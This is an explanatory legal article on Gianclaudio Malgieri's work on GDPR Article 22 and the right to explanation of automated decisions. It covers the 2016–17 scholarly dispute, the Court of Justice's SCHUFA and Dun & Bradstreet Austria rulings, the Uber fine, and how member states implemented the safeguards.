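# Gianclaudio Malgieri on automated decisions, Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to explanation

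## What Article 22 says and why a right to explanation was disputed

Gianclaudio Malgieri is a legal scholar who studies what European data protection law requires when software makes decisions about people. He studied law in Pisa, earned his doctorate at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and is now an associate professor at eLaw, the Center for Law and Digital Technologies at Leiden University. His Leiden staff page, *Gianclaudio Malgieri*, lists data protection, AI regulation, digital vulnerability and "AI explainability rights" among his research fields.

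Much of that work concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 25 May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that software makes on its own. Since 2016, lawyers have argued over whether the GDPR gives people a right to explanation, meaning a right to learn why an automated system reached a particular decision about them.

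The largest fine so far for breaking Article 22 came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority ordered Uber to pay €824,990,000 because its software had deactivated drivers' accounts. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator, the CNIL, through a human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that, from 2018 to 2022, Uber had breached Article 22 by making fully automated decisions and Article 13 by telling drivers too little about them. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, summarised the outcome in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed. As of October 2026, no court had given a final ruling.

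Uber and the Dutch authority disagree about the facts. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the authority's account, in which Uber blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings, with no human involved at any point. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021.

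### How Article 22 works

Article 22(1) gives the data subject, the person whose personal data a company or public body is processing, a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them "similarly significantly".

Uber clearly made a decision, because an account stopped working. It is harder to tell whether there was a decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, answered that question in 2023 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA.

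The word "solely" has caused more dispute, because it is unclear whether Article 22 still applies when an employee clicks "approve" without looking. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, thought that even nominal human involvement might be enough to take a decision out of the article. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the rule to cover decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, but the final law left out "predominantly". Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that this reading would leave the provisions with almost no purpose. The regulators agreed with Selbst and Powles. In draft guidelines of 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, asked for review by someone with "the authority and competence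 to change the decision". If the Dutch authority is right about the facts, Uber's system fails any version of this test. If Uber is right that its policies included human reviews, the appeal courts may have to consider how substantial those reviews were.

Nobody has a legal right to a loan or a job interview, so a refusal by software usually doesn't change the applicant's legal status, and it falls under Article 22 only if its effect counts as "similarly significant". Recital 71, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own, mentions online credit applications and e-recruiting as examples. Beyond such examples the phrase is vague, and Wachter and colleagues worried that people might have to prove how badly a decision had affected them. The drivers had little difficulty proving this, since a blocked account meant no rides and no income.

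When these conditions are met, a controller, meaning the company or public body that decides why and how to process the data, may still automate the decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under Article 22(3), a controller who relies on contract or consent must put suitable safeguards in place, including "at least" the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. When the controller relies on a law, that law must itself lay down suitable measures, so each national legislature writes its own. Article 22 does not define "necessary", and Wachter and colleagues thought this invited companies to define it themselves.

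Article 22(4) is stricter about special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade-union membership, health and sexual orientation. A controller may base an automated decision on these only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and needs suitable safeguards either way. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, pointed out that the rule causes problems whether it is read narrowly or broadly. If it covers only variables that directly record a trait such as ethnicity, a lender's model can reach much the same result using postcodes. If it also covers every variable that correlates with ethnicity, finding them all in a large dataset may be impossible, and a model without them may be useless.

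### A ban, or a right that someone has to invoke

The "right not to be subject to" such decisions could mean either that controllers may not take them unless one of the three exceptions applies, or that controllers may take them until the person objects.

Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, describe what follows from each reading. If Article 22 is a prohibition, the law protects people by default, and a controller who automates outside the exceptions risks a fine even if the decision harmed nobody. If it is a right to invoke, a controller may automate as long as it can take the decision another way when a person asks, and it breaks the law only if it refuses. The second reading gives people much weaker protection in practice, because they can object only to something they know about. The Dutch authority found that Uber had not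 properly told its drivers about its system, yet under this reading they would have had to object to it.

The ambiguity dates back to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced. The Directive used similar wording, and member states implemented it differently. Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and five others wrote a general prohibition into their laws, while the United Kingdom let people request that no automated decision be made about them. Under the GDPR, most scholars and the Working Party have favoured the prohibition, as have one Austrian and two Dutch courts, though the courts gave no reasons. One argument for this reading is that Parliament's draft contained a right to "object" to profiling, and the final text omits that verb. Thouvenin and colleagues argued instead for a right that people must invoke. The Court of Justice settled the point in favour of a prohibition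 in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, and the Dutch authority relied on the prohibition in its action against Uber. The European Commission has since proposed to restructure the article.

### What people are entitled to know

Article 22 does not mention explanations. The GDPR's rules on what controllers must tell people are in Articles 13 to 15, and three provisions there share the same wording. They require the controller to tell the person that automated decision-making of the Article 22 kind exists and to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and the "envisaged consequences" of the processing. The controller must provide this unprompted under Article 13(2)(f), which applies when it collects data from the person, and Article 14(2)(g), which applies when it gets the data from somewhere else. Article 15(1)(h) is part of the right of access, so a person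 can request the information at any time.

The GDPR mentions an explanation of a decision only once, in recital 71. The recital lists nearly the same safeguards as Article 22(3) but adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Most of the debate in 2016 and 2017 was about how much legal force those words have, and whether the GDPR's requirement to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" makes them unnecessary.

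### The dispute of 2016 and 2017

In a June 2016 paper for machine-learning researchers, Goodman and Flaxman, both at Oxford, wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to explanation, and the press repeated the claim. Their legal reasoning was brief. They noted that Article 22 requires safeguards without listing them all, and that Articles 13 and 14 require meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They then asked what it would take to explain an algorithm's decision. They thought an explanation would at least have to show how the inputs relate to the prediction, such as which features count most and whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan if the applicant belongs to a minority.

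They had a good reason for wanting explanations, which they illustrated with a simulation. Every applicant in it, white or non-white, had a 95 per cent chance of repaying a loan, and the software approved only those for whom the lower end of its confidence interval was above 90 per cent. It always approved white applicants but rejected all non-white applicants if they made up less than 30 per cent of the population, because it had too little data on them to narrow the interval enough. Deleting sensitive variables doesn't fix this kind of fault; someone has to understand how the system reaches its results. This is the strongest part of the paper, but it shows why a right to explanation would be useful, not whether the legislature had created one.

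Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR had not created a right to explanation. They distinguished explanations by subject and timing. An explanation can concern *system functionality*, meaning how a system works in general, such as the kinds of data it uses and the categories in its decision tree. Or it can concern a *specific decision*, including the person's data, the weight each item carried and the reasons for the result. It can also come before or after the decision. A credit agency can tell applicants in advance what its scoring system looks at and what a low score might lead to. It can explain why an applicant got her score only afterwards, unless the model is so simple that she could work it out beforehand. On this analysis, people were claiming a right to an explanation of a specific decision after it was made, and Wachter and colleagues looked for that right in three places.

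The first was the list of safeguards in Article 22(3), which does not include an explanation. Recital 71 includes one, but recitals are not legally binding. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may cast light on a legal rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule". During the drafting, in 2013, the European Parliament proposed putting a right to an explanation of the decision in the binding article. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, suggested putting it in the recital, and the final text followed the Council. Wachter and colleagues concluded that the legislators had left it out of the article on purpose, and added that a regulator could hardly fine a company for breaking a duty that nobody had clearly laid down.

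Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to notify people when collecting their data, or soon after obtaining it from someone else. This notice comes before there is any decision to explain, so it can only describe the system in general.

The right of access in Article 15 was harder to dismiss, because a person can use it after the decision. Wachter and colleagues relied on its wording. They argued that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, that the German version refers to intended effects, and that the phrase as a whole repeats Articles 13 and 14. They also looked at how countries had applied the similar right in the 1995 Directive, to "knowledge of the logic involved". In France and the UK, controllers had to name the factors in a decision but not their exact weights. German courts let SCHUFA keep its scoring formula secret in a case that ended in 2014. But an Austrian decision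 had extended the right to the criteria and their weighting, subject to trade secrets. The German court had also held that SCHUFA's scores merely prepared a decision by a human, so it never ruled on how much of the logic a person may see.

From this they derived a narrower "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. They were more cautious than their title suggests. They conceded that the wording of Article 15 alone could not provide certainty, and they thought it possible that courts would read a right to explanation into Article 22(3), on the ground that nobody can contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it.

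The drafting history is their best argument, and it is hard to answer if the claim is that Article 22(3) already spelled out such a right. But the safeguards in Article 22(3) are a minimum ("at least"), so the recital could still guide a court in deciding what else is suitable. The negotiations they describe were also about Article 22, which makes them weak evidence of what counts as "meaningful" information under Article 15. The argument from "envisaged" is similarly incomplete, because that word describes the consequences and leaves open whether the "logic involved" is the logic of the system or of one decision.

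Selbst and Powles complained that neither Oxford paper had paid proper attention to the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", which they thought best supported a right to explanation. They argued that the "right to be informed" was itself a right to one type of explanation. Since Articles 13 to 15 set out the data subject's rights, they reasoned that the information must be meaningful to her, and she presumably has no technical training. How much she needs depends on what she wants to do with it, but it must at least let her exercise her rights, such as contesting the decision under Article 22(3) or working out whether she has a discrimination claim. This is a strong point because it rests on binding text and does not need the recital, although they thought the recital helped. They did not want courts to fix one form of explanation for every system, so they saw little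 use in strictly separating explanations of systems from explanations of decisions, or those given before a decision from those given after. They regarded a technology's inability to provide what the law requires as a problem for the technology.

Malgieri and Giovanni Comandé also defended such a right in 2017, calling it a right to legibility. In November of that year, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell repeated that a legally binding right to explanation "does not exist in the GDPR" (*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, 2017). They recommended telling people what would have had to be different for them to get another result, which a company can do without disclosing how its model works.

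The Working Party's advice fell somewhere in between. It told companies to find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on in reaching the decision" (quoted in Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), without necessarily disclosing the full algorithm. A rationale might satisfy Selbst and Powles, while a list of criteria is closer to what Wachter and colleagues thought the law required.

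Edwards and Veale (2017), in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to explanation was worth fighting for. They argued that the conditions that trigger any such right are restrictive and unclear, and that the explanations computer scientists know how to produce may not be the "meaningful information" lawyers have in mind. How good an explanation can be depends on what kind someone wants, how many variables the system uses and who is asking. They saw most promise in "subject-centric" explanations, which explore how a model behaves around one person's case. Open Rights Group's *Machine learning and the right to explanation in GDPR* notes that even these are severely limited when the data are too complex.

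Edwards and Veale worried more deeply about what they called a "transparency fallacy". In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they wrote that individual rights have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person, and that a right to information can create the illusion of a remedy. They preferred to develop other parts of the GDPR, including the rights to erase data and to move it elsewhere, certification, and the impact assessments that controllers must carry out before risky processing.

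The Uber case mostly supports them. The drivers needed an association to complain for them, and the fine came six years after the 2020 complaint. But information rights did help. A Swiss group, PersonalData.io, helped the drivers seek data about the decisions affecting their work, and according to Sterling those efforts eventually led to the Dutch investigation. Few people have that kind of help, and many do not know their rights. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know that they have a right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

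## The right to legibility and how the Court of Justice has ruled since

In *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, Malgieri and Comandé (2017) argued that the GDPR requires information to be both transparent and comprehensible, a combination they called legibility. A lender that hands over its source code is being transparent, but few applicants could read it, while a statement that the lender "looks at your financial history" is easy to understand but leaves out almost everything an applicant would need to challenge a refusal.

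Comandé is a law professor at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa. He and Malgieri pointed out that some machine-learning systems are unintelligible even to the controllers that use them. Such a controller has to find out how its system works before it can explain it to anyone else. A summary by Comandé's school, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, therefore uses the term "legibility-by-design", which means that people should be able to understand for themselves how a system works and how it affects them. According to the school, Malgieri and Comandé also valued transparency as a way to hold the users of algorithms to account, and to audit algorithms or correct unknown biases. A later paper by Kaminski and Malgieri, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, describes legibility as the main aim of the GDPR's individual rights.

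### The argument for legibility

Malgieri and Comandé read Articles 13 to 15 together with Article 22. Article 15(1)(h) supports this reading because it refers to Article 22 by number. On this reading, information is "meaningful" if it lets the person use her Article 22 rights, including the right to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the wording that Article 15 shares with Articles 13 and 14. But a person can use Article 15 after the decision, when a controller has more to tell her, so the same words may then require more.

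They also argued that a decision can be "solely" automated when a human takes part only in name. The main reason for this reading is practical, since the word itself doesn't settle the question. Otherwise, a company could escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve". Wachter and colleagues could reply that the legislators dropped the words "or predominantly". This is a good argument against applying Article 22 to decisions in which a human does some of the real work, but a weaker one against applying it to rubber-stamping, because an employee who approves everything contributes nothing to the decision.

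Malgieri and Comandé's claim about "similarly significant" effects is more ambitious. They wanted these to include price discrimination and manipulative marketing, and their article opens with a warning about algorithms that exploit consumers' particular vulnerabilities to change what they buy. The phrase is broad enough to allow this, but the examples in recital 71, online credit and recruitment, involve refusing people something important. A very high insurance premium can amount to a refusal, but it is hard even to identify the decision in a manipulative advertisement. The argument for including such cases rests mostly on policy, and Wachter and colleagues, who already thought the phrase too vague, could object that stretching it makes the law less predictable.

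Malgieri and Comandé argued that providing "meaningful information" requires a controller to make legible both the algorithm's architecture (how it is built) and its implementation (how the controller uses it). The distinction is useful because the same score might be one factor among many at one bank and an automatic cut-off at another. Neither term appears in the GDPR, but Article 12(1), which is binding, requires controllers to give information in an "intelligible" form, and Article 15(1)(h) covers the significance and "envisaged consequences" of the processing as well as its logic. Wachter and colleagues would answer that "envisaged" consequences are those a controller can describe in advance, for everyone.

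Malgieri and Comandé accepted that trade secrets may limit access, but they thought the law generally favours data protection when the two conflict. Recital 63 of the GDPR gives them some support, because it protects trade secrets but adds that this should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Recital 35 of the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive also states that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data. But both are recitals, so the argument has the same weakness as one that relies on recital 71. Wachter and colleagues could also point to the German courts, which had let SCHUFA keep its formula secret.

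Malgieri and Comandé recommended that controllers carry out a "legibility test" to make sure they comply with the GDPR. The regulation doesn't mention such a test, so a regulator could fine a company for giving poor information but not for skipping the test.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice rejected the view that SCHUFA's scores merely prepared a decision by someone else. That view had helped SCHUFA succeed in the older German litigation. In the new case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

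Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024) summarised the ruling in his opinion on the Court's next credit-scoring case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. (An Advocate General's opinion advises the judges before they rule but does not bind them.) Under the ruling, a bureau that automatically calculates a score is itself taking an Article 22 decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the bureau would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually couldn't, because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

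The Court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on the score. SCHUFA's scores were an easy case because the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. It would be harder to decide a case in which the bank seriously weighs the score against payslips and an interview. Under the ruling, token human involvement, such as an employee's signature on the refusal, doesn't help the bureau if the bank nearly always follows the score. The ruling does not establish how much a human must do when one company both runs the software and makes the decision, as Uber did.

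The Court also did not decide in 2023 how much SCHUFA had to disclose. Its Advocate General in that case, Priit Pikamäe, had said that people should get "sufficiently detailed explanations" of the method and the reasons for a result. In a commentary, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc interpreted his opinion and the judgment together as pointing to "a rather widely applicable right to explanation". The Court ruled on that right 14 months after the SCHUFA judgment.

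### The refusal of a €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her any more.

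The company had given CK little more than a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h). That judgment became final, and the City Council of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The company provided nothing new, but the council decided that it had already done enough. CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

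That court had to work out what the company owed her, so it appointed an expert. The expert thought she needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the company should supply other people's scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check all this. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised. This information would have let her check the calculation fully, but it would also have exposed other people's data and the formula that Dun & Bradstreet wanted to protect. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

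Richard de la Tour's opinion of September 2024 built on Pikamäe's (AlgoSoc, 2024). He cited Malgieri and Comandé twice, first on the word "meaningful", which in some language versions stresses that the information should be comprehensible and in others that it should be significant. He thought it had to be both. He then quoted their remark that algorithms are often "not only unknown but also unintelligible" to individuals to support his view that controllers need not disclose the details of their algorithms. He also listed Kaminski and Malgieri's paper among the scholarship on the subject, next to papers from both sides of the 2016–17 dispute. But he relied mainly on the Court's earlier case law on access to data and on the regulators' guidelines.

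In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The Court cited no scholars. It based its reading partly on a comparison of language versions (the Czech text refers to a "procedure" and the Polish to "principles") but mainly on the provision's purpose, because a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't properly contest it under Article 22(3).

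This is very hard to reconcile with the main conclusion of Wachter and colleagues, because it covers the result of a particular decision and a person can invoke it afterwards. Loredan (2026), in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability by Design*, wrote that the Court had "arguably confirmed" the right to an explanation. For decisions under Article 22, "arguably" seems too cautious. Wachter and colleagues' view of recital 71 holds up better, because the Court used the recital to interpret a binding article and not as a source of rights in itself. But that article was Article 15, where they had found only a right to general information.

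The Court did not require the controller to give CK everything on the expert's list. It held that a controller cannot satisfy the duty just by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The controller must still explain a complex process, however. For profiling like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the controller to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. That is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended in 2017.

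Richard de la Tour had gone somewhat further than the Court. He wanted the controller to describe the criteria and their weighting, and to say enough for the person to verify that the method led to the result. The Court repeated the regulators' advice to convey the rationale or the criteria in simple terms, but it didn't mention the weighting or a way to verify that the method led to the result. It said that people can check their own data under another part of Article 15(1). CK can therefore find out whether the company has her date of birth right, but it is less clear how she can find out whether its explanation is true. That matters because the company had already given her an account that seemed to contradict the facts. The Court addressed this contradiction by saying that if the company had really produced a different profile for the phone operator, CK could get access to it, and the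 company would have to explain why it differed from the result it had sent her.

The Court rejected an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business or trade secret, because national legislators cannot decide the outcome of such conflicts in advance. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the competent authority or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The person may therefore have to trust a judge's assessment of material she cannot read, a drawback the Vienna court had also seen. The procedure is still a large improvement on letting the controller decide alone. Richard de la Tour expected most explanations to avoid the problem, since they need not include the algorithm.

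The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so the case went back to Vienna, where the Administrative Court must determine what Dun & Bradstreet has to tell CK. The interpretation also binds other national courts facing a similar issue, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). By the time of the ruling, CK had held a final judgment in her favour for more than five years. Edwards and Veale warned that individual rights put too much of the burden on individuals, and their warning applies to her at least as well as to the Uber drivers.

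### What the applicant would be told

The judgment doesn't reveal why CK failed the credit check. Suppose the company scored people by age, sex and address, and she failed because it had recorded her as living in a district where many people don't pay their bills.

Under the "right to be informed", the company would tell CK that it calculates scores automatically, that it uses age, sex and address, and that a low score may lead a business to refuse a contract. Wachter and colleagues described the GDPR as requiring "meaningful, but properly limited, information". Every applicant could get the same text. CK would know that her address might have mattered, but not that it was the reason she was refused the contract. The answer she actually got, about "equal weighting", was roughly as general.

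Legibility would require the company to explain, in terms CK can follow, how it combines the three factors and how the score is used in practice. If the phone operator automatically rejected everyone below a certain score, she should learn that too. She would be less certain to learn which factor was decisive for her, since a company could describe both the architecture and the implementation in general terms. But legibility is meant to enable people to contest decisions, and CK could hardly contest hers without knowing that the problem was her address.

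The Court's ruling requires the company to explain what it did with her own data. The company might tell her that she would have passed with an address in another district. She could then have the address corrected if it was out of date or, if it was right, argue that her neighbours' unpaid bills are a poor reason to refuse her a €10 contract. But such a counterfactual can also mislead by omission. If a man at the same address would have passed, the company could truthfully tell her about the address and say nothing about her sex, which might be the basis of a discrimination claim. The Court said only that a national court could find such an explanation sufficient, so the Vienna court could ask for more.

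### How the article's claims compare with the rulings

The Court agreed with Malgieri and Comandé, and with Selbst and Powles, that Article 15 has to be read in the light of Article 22. It also agreed with Malgieri and Comandé that information must be both relevant and understandable, although it never used the word "legibility". The two standards may diverge in practice, because the Court also wants explanations to be concise, and a concise explanation of a complicated model has to leave a lot out.

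Their claim about nominal human involvement has only indirect support. The SCHUFA ruling covers a score that a third party relies on heavily, and neither case required the Court to decide whether a decision falls outside Article 22 when an employee approves it without meaningfully reviewing it.

The Court has not yet ruled on price discrimination or manipulative marketing. Both cases involved credit scores that led to a refusal, which is close to the example in recital 71. In the case about a €10 phone contract, the Vienna court assumed that Article 22 applied and didn't ask about the threshold for a significant effect, so the case doesn't show that the threshold is low.

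The requirement to explain what the controller "actually applied" overlaps with the idea of implementation. It is narrower in that the Court did not say Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the phone operator used the score. But it is also stricter, because the Court required the company to explain CK's own result, whereas a description of architecture and implementation might cover only the system in general.

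The Court agreed that trade secrecy cannot justify a blanket refusal. It said authorities and courts should balance the interests case by case, and it did not adopt a general preference for data protection. Richard de la Tour had considered recital 35 of the Trade Secrets Directive and concluded that the GDPR's own provisions pointed towards balancing.

The Court did not require anything like a legibility test either. Controllers must give an adequate explanation when someone asks for one, but they can decide how to prepare. A company that uses a model it doesn't understand would still be wise to run such a test beforehand, because the Court will not accept the model's complexity as an excuse.

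## How EU countries wrote their own safeguards

The Court of Justice interprets the GDPR for the whole EU, but Article 22(2)(b) requires legislatures to write safeguards into any law that authorises automated decisions. Tax offices and benefits agencies are the obvious users of such laws, because they have no contract with the people they assess and can't easily rely on their consent.

Article 22(2)(b) does not list the safeguards that national laws must provide. Article 22(3) gives people the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, but only when a controller relies on contract or consent. *The new normal data protection in the era of automation* (Regulating for Globalization, 2020) therefore warned that protection could differ significantly between countries. Recital 71 calls for all three rights and an explanation "in any case", but it is not binding.

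EU law still limits what national legislatures can do. In *If it ain't broke, don't fix it?*, a collection by Kloza, Drechsler and colleagues, Julien Rossi points out that people can challenge a national law for falling short of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Rossi thinks the Charter guarantees them a legal remedy and an explanation even under the exception for decisions authorised by national law. The Court of Justice has also shown that it will examine such laws. In the SCHUFA case, it doubted whether Germany's provision on credit scoring was compatible with the GDPR.

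### The 2019 comparison

Malgieri compared the national laws in *Automated decision-making in the EU Member States*, published in Computer Law & Security Review in 2019, when the EU had 28 members. Nine had specific rules on automated decisions: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, the Netherlands, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. He sorted countries into four groups, which *The Use of Algorithms within Administrative Procedures* reproduces.

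| Approach | What the national law does | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Creates no specific exception under Article 22(2)(b) | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neutral | Creates an exception but no specific safeguards | Germany; partly Austria and Belgium |
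| Procedural | Prescribes steps such as notice and review, or a form of algorithmic impact assessment | Ireland, United Kingdom; partly Slovenia |
| Proactive | Adds new safeguards, such as a right to know how an algorithm weights its criteria | France, Hungary |

The Netherlands is not in any of these groups. Its implementing act permits automated decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public-interest task, unless they are based on profiling. For controllers outside the public administration, the three rights in Article 22(3) are sufficient safeguards under the act, so it adds little to the GDPR's own list.

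The classification describes data protection acts well, but it can mislead about a country's law as a whole. Spain is in the "negative" group, yet it has regulated automated decisions by public bodies for decades. A 1992 law required authorities to approve their programs in advance and publish the programs' characteristics. In 2007 Spain replaced this with a much weaker duty to name the body responsible for the system and the body that hears challenges, and later legislation kept that model. Estonia is in the same group, but according to De Bellis's *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, its tax authority may issue an order automatically only if software can verify all the conditions for making it.

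### Explanations in France and Hungary

France's data protection act of 1978 already restricted automated decisions. Djeffal (2020) traces Article 22 back to that act in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*. The act followed a scandal over SAFARI, a government plan to link the state's files on each citizen. Lawmakers worried that officials would use computers to avoid responsibility for their decisions, especially decisions that required interpreting the law.

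The present French duties to explain come mostly from a 2016 law on digital government, which changed the code governing relations between the public and the administration. An authority that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person asks, it must also disclose:

- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
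- which criteria it applied to the person's situation and, where relevant, how it weighted them

The authority must put all this in language the person can understand. Authorities with more than 50 staff must also publish the rules behind the main algorithms they use for individual decisions.

The French duty to disclose weighting goes further than the Court of Justice did in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which did not mention weighting. If a French agency refuses someone a benefit, she can ask how heavily her income counted, and the answer might reveal that the agency used last year's figure. The duty also covers decisions in which an algorithm merely assisted an official, but it binds only public authorities. Customers of a French bank have to rely on Article 15 of the GDPR, as customers do elsewhere in the EU.

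In 2018 France let authorities take individual decisions by algorithm alone, provided they use no sensitive data. McCullagh, Tambou and Bourton (2019), in *National Adaptations of the GDPR*, list this among the most disputed parts of the new French act. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French statutes, upheld it with limits. An authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and in a form she can understand, how it processed her data. It therefore may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the controller supervises and validates the changes. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm whose workings it cannot disclose without breaching a protected secret.

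Under that last limit, secrecy can prevent a decision from being automated in France. Secrecy is usually a reason to refuse information instead, as trade secrets generally were under the Austrian rule that the Court of Justice rejected in 2025. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision in France has also been void if it omits the notice about the algorithm, which gives authorities a reason to include the notice even if nobody asks for an explanation.

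French law has large exceptions, though. De Bellis considered a taxpayer who was penalised because a data-mining program had flagged possible fraud. Under French tax law, the taxpayer could see the documents held against them, but not the program's source code, because the code on public administration exempts information whose release could hamper the prevention of offences. The people with most at stake may therefore learn less than someone questioning a decision about a routine benefit.

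Hungary's act is less detailed. If a person asks, the controller must tell them the method and criteria behind the automated decision. The act has no equivalent of the French list, so in practice a controller has much more room to answer in general terms. Malgieri grouped the two countries together because both give people information that Article 22(3) does not mention.

### Notice, review and impact assessment

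The British rule Malgieri examined, section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, applied when a law required or authorised an automated decision. The controller had to tell the person in writing, as soon as reasonably practicable, that software alone had made the decision. The person then had a month to ask the controller to reconsider it or make a new decision that was not solely automated. The controller had to consider any relevant information the person sent, comply with the request, and report in writing what it had done and the result.

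These steps address two problems that the bare right to human intervention in Article 22(3) leaves open. People can't ask for human intervention if they don't know that no human was involved, and a controller could otherwise ignore their request. The Irish Data Protection Act 2018 is closer to the GDPR's list, requiring arrangements that let people make representations, request human intervention and request an appeal.

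Castets-Renard (2019) argued in *Accountability of Algorithms in the GDPR and Beyond* that a right to deal with a human doesn't ensure that anyone understands the decision. The reviewer may be unable to examine it properly if the system uses another company's data or an opaque model. This objection applies to both countries. The British procedure was vulnerable to it because it guaranteed a reply but not an informed reviewer. The French Constitutional Council's approach deals with the problem earlier, by barring authorities from leaving a decision to a system they cannot explain.

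Under the Slovenian bill described in the 2019 study, controllers had to assess in advance how automated decision-making would affect human rights. Such an assessment can reveal faults that individuals could not spot from their own cases, like a higher error rate for one ethnic group. Slovenia did not adopt its implementing act until December 2022, the last member state to do so, and the study's account may not reflect what controllers there must do now.

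Germany's rule is much narrower than any of these and covers only claims under insurance contracts. An insurer may let software decide a claim if it grants the request in full or if it applies binding fee schedules for medical treatment. If it refuses any part of a claim under those schedules, it must offer the three rights in Article 22(3) and tell the customer about them no later than in the refusal. The label "neutral" slightly understates what this rule does, because many customers would never learn of their rights without that notice. Still, the customer gets no explanation beyond what the GDPR already provides.

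### May states widen Article 22, and are favourable decisions exempt?

The differences between these laws led Malgieri to ask whether a state may extend the rules to decisions that Article 22 does not cover. The GDPR applies directly in every member state, so national legislatures may vary it only where it allows. Article 22(2)(b) lets them authorise automated decisions subject to safeguards. That provision would be a weak legal basis for banning private lenders from using scores that an employee seriously reviews. The French duties have a stronger legal basis because they concern how public authorities account for their own decisions, and Article 6 of the GDPR allows states to adopt more specific rules for processing in the public interest. A state can therefore extend protection against its own agencies much more easily than against companies.

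Malgieri also asked whether favourable decisions escape Article 22, as some national laws imply. Germany exempts insurance claims that the insurer grants in full, and Ireland exempts legally authorised decisions that grant the person's request. Article 22(1) itself covers decisions with "legal effects", good or bad, while the EU's parallel directive on police data refers to an "adverse legal effect". The legislators adopted both texts together, so they evidently knew how to limit a rule to harmful decisions.

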